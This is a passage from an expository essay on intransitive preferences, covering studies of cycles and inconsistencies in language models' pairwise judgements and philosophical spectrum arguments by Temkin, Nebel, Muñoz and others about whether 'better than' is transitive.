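This looks much better than the moral results, but the two studies treated position differently. Song and colleagues combined the answers from both orders before testing them, so a model that chose only by position would appear to pick each option half the time. A chooser who drew every possible ranking equally often would produce the same frequencies, so they fit a mixture of orderings very well. The mixture hypothesis fit best for the base models, which had no such fine-tuning, but this may only mean that they had no preferences between the gambles. Song and two of those colleagues later worked on the moral test, which kept the two orders apart and so exposed the reversed rankings.

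## Where a model's cycles come from

A model's answers can form a cycle because it chooses inconsistently between nearly equal options, because the order or wording of the question affects its answers, because it compares different pairs on different grounds, or because it switches between several rankings. Each cause should produce a different pattern of answers, so an evaluator can partly tell them apart. The evidence points to more than one cause. It also shows that some intransitivity is error, because models are inconsistent in similar ways when they compare the populations of cities, which have a correct order.

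### Close calls and position effects

If random variation is the cause, cycles should cluster among nearly equal options, run in either direction about equally often, and become rarer as the evaluator collects more answers. For example, if a model follows its ranking 60% of the time on every pair, collecting 100 answers per pair instead of 20 cuts the share of triads with an observed majority cycle from 8.5% to 1.6%. Wasson and colleagues read the choice probabilities directly from the models, so sampling can't explain the cycles they found.

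If the position of the options causes the cycles, they should change when the evaluator swaps the options, and most should disappear after averaging over both orders.

Language models that grade other models' work show both patterns. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare three chatbots' replies to the same instructions, showing each pair of replies in both orders and averaging the verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo's judgements were non-transitive on about 4% of instructions when the three chatbots differed widely in ability, and on more than 8% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive on 21% to 23% regardless of the gap in ability, not far below the 25% that random verdicts would produce. On over 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts depended on the order of the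 replies.

Some of GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive judgements had a cause other than position, since they came from instructions where reversing the order changed none of its verdicts. Asking the grader to reason step by step reduced its position bias but made its judgements less transitive, as it did for the older models that Liu and colleagues tested. These two graders are several generations old, but position effects haven't gone away. Huang found that reasoning changed the response biases of ten newer models but didn't remove them.

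Even a small amount of intransitivity can affect a leaderboard. Graders often rank chatbots by how often each beats one fixed baseline, so Xu and colleagues used each of 20 chatbots in turn as the baseline, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. When they switched from one baseline to another, an average of only 61% of the chatbots kept the same rank, although the overall win rates contained no majority cycle.

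### Different grounds for different pairs

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a sensible-looking rule that produces cycles without any randomness. An employer considers intelligence far more important than experience but knows that IQ scores are imprecise. The employer therefore picks the brighter of two applicants only if their scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. These three applicants are enough to create a cycle:

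| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 121 | 6 |
| Y | 123 | 4 |
| Z | 125 | 2 |

X beats Y and Y beats Z on experience, because the IQ gap in each pair is only 2 points. But Z beats X on IQ, because the gap between them is 4 points.

A chooser who follows this rule should produce the same cycle, in the same direction, every time. The cycle should also disappear if the evaluator spaces the options differently. For example, if neighbouring applicants were 5 points apart, the employer would always pick the brighter one, and the ranking would be transitive.

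Tversky tested the rule on students' choices between gambles. He predicted that they would pick the larger prize when the chances of winning differed only slightly, but the better chance of winning when the difference was large. In one group of 36 students, 13 showed the predicted pattern. When he doubled the steps between the chances of winning, only six of them did.

He also asked 36 students to choose between college applicants, and invited back the 15 whose choices seemed to follow the rule. In the second session, 30.7% of their triads were intransitive. The threshold rule predicted 30.2%, while the best-fitting transitive hypothesis predicted 19.9%. None of the students had noticed the intransitivity. One called the rule "a reasonable way to make choices" after hearing it explained.

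Researchers dispute whether the cycles in Tversky's gambling data were statistically significant, but the proposed mechanism, that people compare gambles one dimension at a time, has held up fairly well. One reanalysis found one significant violation of transitivity among his eight participants. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed his data and four replications. Using more accurate methods, they found three significant violations among the eight. They also fitted models in which people compare gambles this way. For two-thirds of the participants whose choices these models could predict, a version that implies majority cycles fitted well and fitted best.

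A chooser can also produce cycles while using all the available information. Suppose a judge scores three wrongs for harm, dishonesty and disloyalty, and gives large differences extra weight by squaring them:

| Wrong | Harm | Dishonesty | Disloyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A is worse than B by 2 on disloyalty, which counts as 4. B is worse than A by 1 on each of the other two dimensions, which together count as 2. So the judge considers A worse than B and, by the same arithmetic, B worse than C and C worse than A. Tversky proved that with three or more dimensions, such a rule is guaranteed to be transitive only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. For about a fifth of the participants in the reanalysis by Ranyard and colleagues, a model that weighs all the differences did significantly better than one with a threshold. These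 results don't settle whether moral value itself could work this way.

Comparison by dimension might explain why GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek produced the same cycle, in both orders, among interrupting the mayor, insulting a woman's looks and refusing to buy American products. The human raters gave these wrongs average scores of 2.8, 3.3 and 2.5, so people at least did not consider them equally bad. An evaluator could test this explanation by changing one feature at a time, such as the cruelty of the insult, and checking whether the cycle disappears where a threshold rule predicts.

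### Several rankings in one model

A mixture of orderings can also produce majority cycles, as in Condorcet's paradox, but the choice of standard doesn't depend on the pair being compared, as it does under Tversky's rule. Chawla and colleagues argue that such a mixture explains language models' inconsistent choices. They suggest that a model absorbs incompatible values from its millions of human authors and from the people who rate its answers during training, so it behaves more like a parliament than a single agent.

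They tested seven open models on four tasks, each with 50 items:

- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, with items from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on human judgements about self-driving cars
- which of two US cities has more inhabitants
- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life

The models compared every pair repeatedly, under four versions of the prompt and in both orders, with random letters as labels. Models trained to reason did so before answering.

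The team first tested whether a single noisy ranking could explain the choices. They ordered the items by average win rate and measured how far each triad fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They then simulated a chooser whose probability of picking one item over another depends only on the gap between the two items' win rates. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real choices fell short by significantly more than the simulated ones.

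The excess persisted within each combination of prompt and order, but its size varied widely. Qwen 3.6 35B's average shortfall on city populations was a negligible 0.02 percentage points larger than in the simulation. OLMo 3 7B's average shortfall on the moral dilemmas was 9.2 points larger than in the simulation.

A single ranking with unequal noise could still produce such shortfalls, but one of the team's examples is harder to explain with any single ranking. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete, which completes a majority cycle.

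Either mechanism could explain the example. The model might use a different feature for each pair, sparing the executive for his status, the old woman for her sex and the athlete for his youth. It might instead switch between rankings based on those features. If it made each of the three choices more than two-thirds of the time, switching between rankings could not explain them.

### How many rankings the choices seem to need

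To see whether several rankings would do better than one, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five. Each ranking k has a weight w, a score s for every item, and a probability a that the model flips a coin instead of using the scores. The probability of choosing x over y is then

p(xy) = the sum over k of w(k) × [ a(k)/2 + (1 − a(k)) / (1 + e^(s(k,y) − s(k,x))) ]

The last fraction is the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the Thurstonian model. In both, a larger gap between scores makes the choice more predictable.

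The team summarized each result as an effective number of rankings, which accounts for their weights. Two rankings with equal weights count as 2, while two with weights of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4.

| Chooser | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |
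| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Humans | 2.6 | – | – | – |

*The fitting procedure did not converge reliably.

Some of the rankings of whom to spare in the moral dilemmas are easy to interpret. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking places children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. The largest component in the human data, with a weight of 59%, is similar. A second component, with a weight of 26%, places doctors, executives and law-abiding people above children and pregnant women. Neither of Gemma 3 12B's two rankings matches either human component. The human components reflect disagreement among many people, so their number isn't a benchmark for how many rankings one person holds.

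DeepSeek's 4.9 rankings is close to the maximum of five that the team allowed. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but was less accurate with five. A figure this high may therefore mean that a few rankings couldn't capture the model's choices, rather than that the model has five moral outlooks.

The best evidence for the mixture is how well it predicts choices it was not fitted to. The team held out every answer for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the mixture and a single Bradley–Terry ranking to the rest, and repeated this for each fifth. In most cases the mixture predicted the held-out choices at least as well as the single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. The gains were small or absent on jokes and city populations. The team attributes this to choices in these two tasks nearly following one ranking, but they also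 found clearly more than one ranking in five of the seven AI models for jokes and in four for populations. At least some of those extra rankings therefore did little to improve prediction.

The researchers also didn't fit the main alternatives, which are a single ranking with unequal noise and a model that compares options by dimension. They acknowledge that their method can't separate several rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons. A mixture of rankings can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo's choices between half-lives departed from the simulated single ranking by 7.7 percentage points even though the fitted mixture put all its weight on one ranking.

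### Cities and half-lives as a control

The factual tasks are the most informative part of the study. Populations and half-lives are numbers, so the true answers form a ranking. Any cycle therefore contains at least one false answer and cannot be justified by a conflict of values.

Some of the errors are not random. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States, but two of DeepSeek's fitted rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, place it third among the 50 cities, while DeepSeek's main ranking places it 41st. Qwen 2.5 14B was similarly inconsistent about Louisville.

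Chawla and colleagues interpret multiple rankings as "value pluralism" in the moral task and as "structured confusion" in the factual ones. Their statistical method finds the same kind of pattern in both, so the distinction comes entirely from the subject matter. The moral rankings could also reflect confusion, since a model could be just as confused about whom the car should hit as about the size of Denver.

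But error may not explain everything. For six of the seven models, the excess over the simulated single ranking was largest in the moral task. DeepSeek's was 7.8 percentage points there, compared with 2.1 for half-lives and 1.7 for populations. Conflicting values could explain the difference, but so could more close calls in the moral task. An evaluator would need factual and moral comparisons that are equally difficult for the model to separate these two explanations.

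### Why most moral choice sets fit no mixture

This study appears to conflict with Wasson's test, in which only 13 of 60 sets of moral choices fitted any mixture of orderings. Chawla and colleagues fitted a special case of such a mixture. A Bradley–Terry model gives the same choice probabilities as drawing complete rankings at random with suitable frequencies, and a coin flip is equivalent to drawing every ranking equally often. Any choices their model reproduced exactly would therefore pass Wasson's test.

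Part of the explanation is how the two studies handled their data. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to choices pooled over four prompts and both orders, whereas Wasson's team analysed each order separately. Pooling can produce a fit that is absent from the separate data, as it did for four of the five models when Wasson's team averaged their own data. The two studies also tested different models, and only Chawla's let the models reason.

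The tests also differ in strictness. Wasson's requires an exact fit, while Chawla's requires only that a mixture predict a limited sample of answers better than one ranking does, which an incorrect mixture can do. A model that picks x over y and y over z every time, but x over z only 90% of the time, fails Wasson's test. Yet a mixture can produce rates of 96.7%, 96.7% and 93.3%, each within about 3 percentage points of the model's, which would look like an excellent fit with a modest number of answers.

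The two results are therefore compatible. A mixture of several rankings often approximates a model's choices better than one ranking with equal noise, but most of the moral choice sets that Wasson's team examined don't fit any mixture exactly. Other researchers could use the published probabilities to calculate how far each set is from the nearest mixture. A large distance would count against the idea that the model is switching between coherent moral outlooks.

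### Transitive choices with inconsistent amounts

A model can also be inconsistent without producing any cycles. Suppose it values A at $10 more than B, B at $10 more than C, and A at $50 more than C. Its preferences are transitive, but no set of dollar values fits its answers, because the first two imply a $20 difference between A and C.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, looked for such inconsistencies in six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They described a customer's preferences and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. One asked for the most the customer would pay for an item. The other presented two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between the two. If the answers come from one utility function, both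 methods should give the same estimate of how much better one offer is than another.

For every model, the team rejected the hypothesis that a single utility function could reproduce the average answers. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in one to six of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model.

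These were consumer choices on someone else's behalf, not moral judgements, and Ford and colleagues did not test whether people would do better. But the same problem could arise in moral evaluations. A model might rate one wrong as worse than another when it scores them separately, then reverse that order when it compares them directly. Its scores would form a ranking, and its direct comparisons might too. Counting cycles within either set would not reveal that the two sets disagree.

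## Spectrum arguments for cycles in value

A person whose preferences form a cycle may be confused or may be switching between standards. Some moral philosophers also take seriously the possibility that the outcomes themselves form a cycle, each better than the next. Their main evidence is the spectrum argument. Temkin, who has developed it for decades, credits Stuart Rachels with the original version, from 1993.

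### From agony to a hangnail

Nebel describes one of Rachels's spectrums, which compares 26 possible lives of equal length. Each life contains one long pain and is otherwise neutral, perhaps because the person is unconscious for the rest of it.

| Life | How long the pain lasts | How intense it is |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | Excruciating agony |
| B | 2 years | Slightly less than in A |
| C | 4 years | Slightly less than in B |
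| D | 8 years | Slightly less than in C |
| … | Twice as long each time | Slightly less each time |
| Y | 16,777,216 years | Mild |
| Z | 33,554,432 years | Slightly less than in Y, like a hangnail |

Most people who compare A with B think B is worse, because a second year of near-agony matters more than a slight drop in intensity. They also think C is worse than B, and so on down to Z, which they think is worse than Y. But they think a year of torture is worse than a hangnail, however long the hangnail lasts.

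These judgements conflict with transitivity. The following three claims cannot all be true:

- Each step makes things worse. B is worse than A, C is worse than B, and so on down to Z, which is worse than Y.
- Z is not worse than A.
- "Worse than" is transitive.

The proof applies transitivity 24 times. C is worse than B and B is worse than A, so C is worse than A. D is worse than C, so D is worse than A. Repeating this step up to Z implies that Z is worse than A, which contradicts the second claim.

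Most people go further than the second claim and believe that Z is *better* than A. If they are right about that and about every step, the 26 lives form a cycle.

Just three lives are also enough to produce the conflict. B is worse than A and Z is not, so there must be a first life in the series that is not worse than A. Suppose it is N, though the argument works whichever life it is. Then M is worse than A and N is worse than M, but N is not worse than A.

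### What the argument assumes

Temkin derives the judgements from two general principles. According to his First Standard View, a more intense pain is better than a longer, less intense one if the difference in intensity is small enough and the difference in duration is large enough. According to his Second Standard View, a pain that would seriously damage someone's life is worse than a much milder one that would hardly affect it, almost regardless of how long the milder one lasts. The two principles apply to different pairs of lives, so they conflict only once transitivity links the neighbouring pairs into a chain from A to Z.

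Temkin has tested both principles on audiences around the world. He first asks whether they would prefer a certain pain or a slightly milder one lasting two, three or five times as long, without saying how intense or how long either pain is. He then describes two very long lives. One includes 15 mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, which a pill would later make the person forget. The other includes 16 mosquito bites a month and no torture. By his estimate, over 95% of people choose the shorter pain in the first case and the extra mosquito bite in the second. These informal polls measure how common the judgements are rather than whether they are true.

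Other cases support the Second Standard View. Temkin thinks that no number of people each enjoying one lick of a lollipop could make up for an innocent person's years of agony and lonely death. But total utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of well-being, accept that enough licks would outweigh the agony, and they offer reasons to distrust people's intuitions about huge numbers.

The argument can be made without anything as hard to imagine as a hangnail that lasts for 33 million years. Richard Kraut's review of Temkin's book describes a version that spreads the harm over more people instead of more time. It starts with ten people who are very seriously depressed six days a week. Next come fifty people who are slightly less depressed, five days a week. The series ends with an enormous population who feel "pretty down" once a month. This version doesn't require very long lives, but it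 does assume that harms to different people can add up to something worse.

The series must also reach the mild pain in a finite number of steps. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected that the general principles don't guarantee this. Suppose agony has an intensity of 100 and a hangnail 10. If the steps can be as small as one likes, the intensities might run 100, 75, 62.5, 56.25 and so on, halving the distance to 50 each time. Every life could then be worse than the one before, but the intensity would never fall below 50. Carlson answers in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* that the argument can use steps of a fixed size. Dropping one point at a time gets from 100 to 10 in 90 steps, and he finds it just as plausible that each of these steps makes things worse. In any case, people can probably distinguish only a finite number of intensities.

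The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. Temkin used to conclude that "better than" is not transitive. He now claims only that transitivity and the two Standard Views are incompatible, and he finds each of them very hard to give up. *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015) agrees that they are incompatible but would keep transitivity in most of Temkin's cases. *Intransitive Ethics* (2009), by contrast, argues that any ethical theory complex enough to be minimally plausible generates intransitive preferences. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (Baumann 2022) denies that rationality always requires transitive preferences, a claim about choosers rather than about value.

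Giving up transitivity would cause practical problems. Temkin describes a buyer who narrows the choice to seven cars and then compares them two at a time, dropping the loser after each test drive. Six comparisons are enough to find the best car if "better than" is transitive. If it isn't, a discarded car could be better than the winner.

### Pleasure and population

The same argument works for pleasure. If A contains a year of ecstasy instead of agony, and each later life contains a slightly milder pleasure that lasts twice as long, then each life seems better than the one before. But many people would prefer the year of ecstasy to 33 million years of mild pleasure.

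A spectrum that varies the number of people instead of years leads to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members have lives barely worth living. *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"* (Persson, 2014) describes a spectrum in which each outcome has at least twice as many people as the one before, at a slightly lower level of well-being, and so seems better. Transitivity then implies that the last outcome is better than the first.

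Parfit's mere addition paradox reaches a similar conflict with only three outcomes. The numbers here are invented to fit Persson's description of it:

| Outcome | Who exists | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at level 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | The same million at level 100, and another million at level 60 | 160 million |
| B | The same 2 million as in A+, all at level 81 | 162 million |

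A+ seems better than A, or at least no worse, because the original million lose nothing and the extra million have good lives. B seems better than A+, because its total well-being is higher and equally distributed. Yet many people don't think B is better than A, because everyone in B has a worse life than anyone in A.

Repeating the two moves leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Each round doubles the population and reduces everyone's well-being to 81% of its previous level. After 20 rounds, about a trillion people have a well-being level of 1.5.

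### Why its defenders deny that this is a sorites puzzle

A spectrum argument looks a lot like the sorites puzzle. If losing a single hair never makes a man bald, he can lose his hairs one by one and never become bald. Philosophers usually attribute this absurd conclusion to the vagueness of the word "bald". Perhaps a spectrum argument goes wrong in the same way.

Temkin denies this, and Kraut agrees with him. The steps in a spectrum are clearly perceptible, unlike those in a sorites, which are too small to notice or care about. Most people who compare a year of agony with two years of slightly milder agony have a definite preference.

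Rejecting the premise also has different implications in the two cases. In the puzzle about baldness, one can reject it by accepting that some particular hair makes the difference between being bald and not, even if nobody knows which. In the spectrum argument, one has to accept that at some point a slightly milder pain is no worse despite lasting twice as long. That is a claim about how bad pains are, and the vagueness of "bald" is no reason to believe it.

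Longer durations make the claim even harder to accept. In a version that Carlson quotes, Rachels (1998) multiplies the duration by 100 at each step, so a year of agony is compared with a century of slightly milder agony. The final pain lasts for 10⁵⁰ years, far longer than the universe has existed. The steps are more convincing than in the doubling version, but the last comparison is harder to imagine.

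Nebel nonetheless suspects that spectrum arguments are instances of the sorites.

### Standards that depend on the comparison

Temkin explains how "better than" could fail to be transitive by contrasting two views of value. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. An evaluator could in principle score each outcome by itself and then compare the scores. If the scores are numbers, "better than" has to be transitive.

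On the Essentially Comparative View, which factors matter, or how much they matter, can depend on the alternative, so an outcome's value can differ from one comparison to another. In the pain spectrum, people roughly multiply intensity by duration to compare A with B, but give intensity priority when they compare A with Z because the gap in intensity is so wide. Rachels similarly holds that pleasures and pains of enormously different intensity differ in kind. Since comparing A with Z uses a different standard from comparing neighbours, the ranking of A and Z doesn't have to follow from the rankings of neighbours.

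The Essentially Comparative View explains the mere addition paradox well. Inequality is a defect of A+ compared with B, because the same two million people could all have been equally well off. It may not be a defect of A+ compared with A, because the inequality came about only by adding people with good lives. If so, A+ has a lower value when compared with B than when compared with A.

Some moral principles produce strict cycles in the same way. On one "person-affecting" principle, an outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, and no outcome can be better or worse for a person who exists in only one of the two. Muñoz applies it to three worlds, giving each person's well-being:

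| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | does not exist |
| Betty | does not exist | 20 | 5 |
| Chico | 5 | does not exist | 20 |

Only Alan exists in both A and B, and A is better for him. Only Betty exists in both B and C, and B is better for her. Only Chico exists in both C and A, and C is better for him. By the principle, then, A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. The cycle is only as credible as the principle, which ranks A above B even though Betty's life in B is the best life in either world.

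Persson accepts the Essentially Comparative View for cases like mere addition but doubts that it explains the spectrum. The same two factors, intensity and duration, are relevant to every pair of pains. The difference between A and Z also consists of the differences between neighbours, so it is unclear why its value shouldn't be their sum. He suspects that Temkin assumes a change in what matters only because the judgements would otherwise conflict. This criticism is fair, because Temkin describes how people's standards shift between near and distant comparisons, but the shift alone doesn't show that both standards are correct.

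### Differences too small to feel

Persson argues that betterness can fail to be transitive even if every outcome's value depends only on its own features. He starts from the idea that value supervenes on other properties, meaning that things can differ in value only if they differ in some other way. But things can differ in other ways without differing in value.

Suppose three painful stimuli have strengths of 1, 2 and 3 units, and a person feels a difference only between stimuli at least 2 units apart. The first and second feel exactly alike, and so do the second and third, but the third hurts more than the first. Persson thinks that a pain has no unfelt aspects, so stimuli that feel exactly alike are equally painful.

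Differences in duration can turn this into a cycle:

| Pain | Strength of the stimulus | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 unit | 60 minutes |
| Y | 2 units | 59 minutes |
| Z | 3 units | 58 minutes |

Y is better than X, because it feels the same and ends sooner. Z is better than Y for the same reason. But Z hurts noticeably more than X, and if that matters more than ending two minutes sooner, X is better than Z.

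Temkin (2014), in *Reply to Persson*, doubts that this is coherent on an Internal Aspects View. Suppose the three pains, X, Y and Z, last equally long. If Y's value depends only on Y and is the same as both X's and Z's, then X and Z must also have the same value, but they don't. The judgement that neighbouring pains are equally bad may be an illusion that would disappear if the person considered all three together. Alternatively, Y's value may change with the pain it is compared to, which is the Essentially Comparative View again. Persson anticipated this objection and answered that the value of a pain cannot be a number. Temkin objects that Persson hasn't explained what it would be instead.

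Even if Persson is right about these three pains, they are not much like the original spectrum, where neighbouring pains clearly feel different. He extends his account to noticeable steps by suggesting that the felt difference between two distant pains can be greater than the sum of the felt differences between neighbours along the way, because some differences in the stimuli can be felt only when they accumulate. This would explain the spectrum only if differences that nobody can feel between neighbours accounted for much of the gap between torture and a hangnail.

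### Fixed values with several dimensions

Muñoz offers a simpler way for internal values to produce cycles. He points out that the Internal Aspects View guarantees transitivity only if each outcome's value is a single number or behaves like one. If value has several dimensions, whether "better than" is transitive depends on the rule for combining them. Cycles can arise even from rules more plausible than counting the dimensions on which each outcome is better.

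Suppose that the value of a pain consists of its intensity, on a scale from 0 to 10, and its duration. The rule for comparing two pains has two parts:

- If the intensities differ by less than 5 points, the pain with the higher product of intensity and duration is worse.
- If they differ by 5 points or more, the more intense pain is worse.

| Pain | Intensity | Duration | Intensity × duration |
|---|---|---|---|
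| X | 10 | 1 year | 10 |
| Y | 7 | 10 years | 70 |
| Z | 4 | 100 years | 400 |

X and Y are 3 points apart in intensity, so Y is worse, by 70 to 10. Y and Z are also 3 points apart, so Z is worse, by 400 to 70. But X and Z are 6 points apart, so X is worse. Z is therefore worse than Y, Y is worse than X, and X is worse than Z, even though the intensity and duration of each pain stay the same throughout.

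Muñoz's own example has 100 populations. Quality of life falls from 100 in the first to 1 in the last, while each population is ten times as large as the one before. The population with more total well-being is better, unless average quality differs by at least 99 points, in which case the one with higher quality is better. The 100th population is therefore better than the 50th, the 50th is better than the first, and the first is better than the 100th. This supports the claim that a spectrum isn't a sorites, because the cycle has only three members and the rule has an exact cut-off.

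The cut-off has odd results. Under the rule for pains, a thousand years at intensity 5 is better than X, but a thousand years at intensity 5.1 is worse.

A gradual rule avoids the sudden change and still produces a cycle. Suppose the more intense pain gets points equal to the square of the difference in intensity, the longer pain gets 10 points for each tenfold increase in duration, and the pain with more points is worse. Between X and Y, X gets 9 points for intensity and Y gets 10 for duration, so Y is worse. Between Y and Z, Y likewise gets 9 points and Z gets 10, so Z is worse. But between X and Z, X gets 36 points and Z gets only 20, so X is worse. The cycle arises because the points for intensity grow faster than the difference in intensity.

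An everyday choice may have the same structure. Temkin once had to choose between no fireplace, a fireplace for $800 and a more comfortable one for $1,100. The better fireplace seemed worth an extra $300, and the basic one seemed worth $800, but $1,100 seemed too much to spend on any fireplace. Muñoz suggests that a big difference in cost decides the matter here, while comfort can decide it when the costs are close. Each option's cost and comfort stay the same whichever alternative it is compared with.

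A defender of the Essentially Comparative View could describe the same cycles instead by saying that duration isn't part of Z's value when Z is compared with X. Muñoz prefers his own description because each dimension should correspond to a real way of being good or bad. A century of pain is bad partly because it lasts so long, even when intensity settles the comparison. He concedes that the two descriptions may not really disagree if theories of value are equivalent whenever they agree about every comparison.

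His argument shows that someone who believes in fixed, internal values can't take transitivity for granted. They would have to defend it separately, for example by giving a reason to think that the dimensions of value always combine by addition. The argument doesn't show that any cyclic rule is true. The evidence for such a rule is still people's judgements about particular cases, including the distant comparisons that utilitarians distrust.

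### Saving the many or the few

Transitivity can also fail without a long series of cases. In 1977 John Taurek argued that the numbers don't count when a rescuer must choose between groups of strangers. On his view, the deaths of five people are not worse than the death of one other person, because no individual suffers a greater loss. *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* (Muñoz 2022) argues that Taurek has to give up transitivity.

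Suppose a rescuer has one dose of a drug. Aaron and Alex need half a dose each, and Betty needs all of it. The rescuer has three options:

| Option | Aaron | Alex | Betty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | lives | lives | dies |
| A1 | lives | dies | dies |
| B1 | dies | dies | lives |

Taurek would accept that A2 is better than A1, since it is better for Alex and worse for nobody. But he would not say that either A1 or A2 is better or worse than B1, because B1 saves different people from the same harm. If "neither is better" means the options are equally good, then A1 is at least as good as B1, and B1 is at least as good as A2. Transitivity then implies that A1 is at least as good as A2, which is false.

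Weyma Lübbe and several others think Taurek can avoid the problem. In A1, the rescuer wastes half a dose that could have saved Alex, and they regard this as a reason to rank A1 below B1. Muñoz replies that the waste isn't worse *for* anyone, since Alex dies in B1 too, and that Taurek was suspicious of badness that isn't bad for anybody in particular.

He also has an example where the waste can't make the difference. Aaron, Alex and Alice each need a third of the dose, while Betty and Boris each need half. The rescuer can save Aaron, Alex and Alice (A3), only Aaron and Alex (A2), only Aaron (A1), both Betty and Boris (B2) or only Betty (B1). A2, A1 and B1 all let someone die needlessly. More people die needlessly in A1 than in B1, but Taurek can't appeal to that without counting numbers, so his view still has the same failure of transitivity among A2, A1 and B1.

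Giving each option a range of numbers instead of a single one doesn't help. Suppose that one option is better than another only if its whole range is higher. A2 is better than A1 and B2 is better than B1, so A2's range is above A1's and B2's is above B1's. If the top of A1's range is at least as high as the top of B1's, A2's range must also be above B1's. If the top of A1's range is lower, B2's range must be above A1's. Either way, an option that saves two people is better than one that saves a different person, which Taurek denies.

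Muñoz therefore gives each option a fixed value with one dimension per person. An option is better only if it is higher on at least one dimension and lower on none, so extra survivors in one group never cancel out a loss in the other.

Whether this is a failure of transitivity depends on what it means for neither option to be better. If saving Aaron and saving Betty are incomparable rather than equally good, A1 is not "at least as good as" B1, and the argument lacks a premise it needs. Taurek's view would then violate completeness, not transitivity. Muñoz treats the options as equally good in a broad sense, which assumes that they are comparable. The same question arises in ordinary choices whenever a small improvement to one option doesn't make it better than the other.

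Taurek's view doesn't lead to a strict cycle when all the harms are equal. An option that is better for someone and worse for nobody always saves more people, so a cycle would require an option to save more people than itself. Michael Otsuka argues that strict cycles appear when the harms differ in size. But he assumes that a serious harm to one person is worse than a somewhat less serious harm to another, and Taurek rejects even that comparison.

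## Arguments that betterness is transitive after all

Defenders of transitivity must hold either that at least one step from one life to the next in the pain spectrum does not make things worse, or that 33 million years of a hangnail is worse than a year of torture. Both claims are hard to believe, so some philosophers begin by arguing that the cycle is even harder to accept.

### Lives that mix pleasure and pain

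Nebel describes a series of 26 lives that each contain both pleasure and pain:

| Life | Pleasure | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100,663,296 years, mild | 1 year of agony |
| B | 50,331,648 years, slightly more intense | 2 years, slightly less intense |
| … | Half as long each time, slightly more intense | Twice as long each time, slightly less intense |
| Y | 6 years, close to ecstasy | 16,777,216 years, mild |
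| Z | 3 years of ecstasy | 33,554,432 years, milder still |

Anyone who thinks each step in the original spectrum makes things worse should think the same here, since the pleasure shrinks while the pain grows. But anyone who thinks a year of agony is worse than any hangnail should think A is worse than Z. They should also call A a bad life and Z a good one, because mild pleasure can't make up for agony and a hangnail can't spoil years of ecstasy.

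Since A is not good and Z is, some life in the series, say N, must be the first good one. Then N, a good life, is worse than M, which isn't good. The argument never uses transitivity, so giving up transitivity doesn't avoid this conclusion.

Nebel considers the conclusion impossible because it violates what he calls the goodness principle, that anything better than something good is itself good. Linguists and philosophers widely accept the same pattern for other adjectives. For example, if Sally is tall for a basketball player and Meg is taller, Meg is also tall for a basketball player.

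Temkin seems to deny that the pattern always holds. In one example, a head starts out evenly covered with hair. Each change adds many hairs but makes their distribution slightly less even, until the head has a bald spot six inches across. The head seems hairier after each change, yet at the end it seems bald. Temkin suggests that "hairy" and "hairier than" have different criteria. Nebel finds this hard to believe because, if extra hair can outweigh a slightly worse distribution when we compare two heads, it should also count when we judge whether a single head is hairy.

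Nebel's second argument for the goodness principle starts from Temkin's suggestion that one outcome is better than another when people have most reason to prefer it. If the principle fails, people might have reason to want one outcome, and reason to prefer a second outcome to it, but no reason to want the second. Nebel doubts that anyone could even have this combination of attitudes.

One could also object that lives are good or bad only relative to a reference point, which moves along the series. Nebel responds by holding the reference point constant. He imagines someone deciding whether to create a child who would live one of the 26 lives. From that neutral position, each life still seems worse than the one before, A still seems bad, and Z still seems good.

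The weak point of the argument is the goodness principle. If a good life is just one that is better than a neutral life, the principle is transitivity applied to three lives, one of them neutral. Someone who thinks the relevant standard changes from one comparison to another can say that it changes here too. Nebel admits that none of his supporting considerations is decisive alone. Still, his argument makes cycles more disturbing. Someone who gave up transitivity might have hoped to keep the rule of choosing good outcomes over those that aren't good, but that rule now looks unsafe as well.

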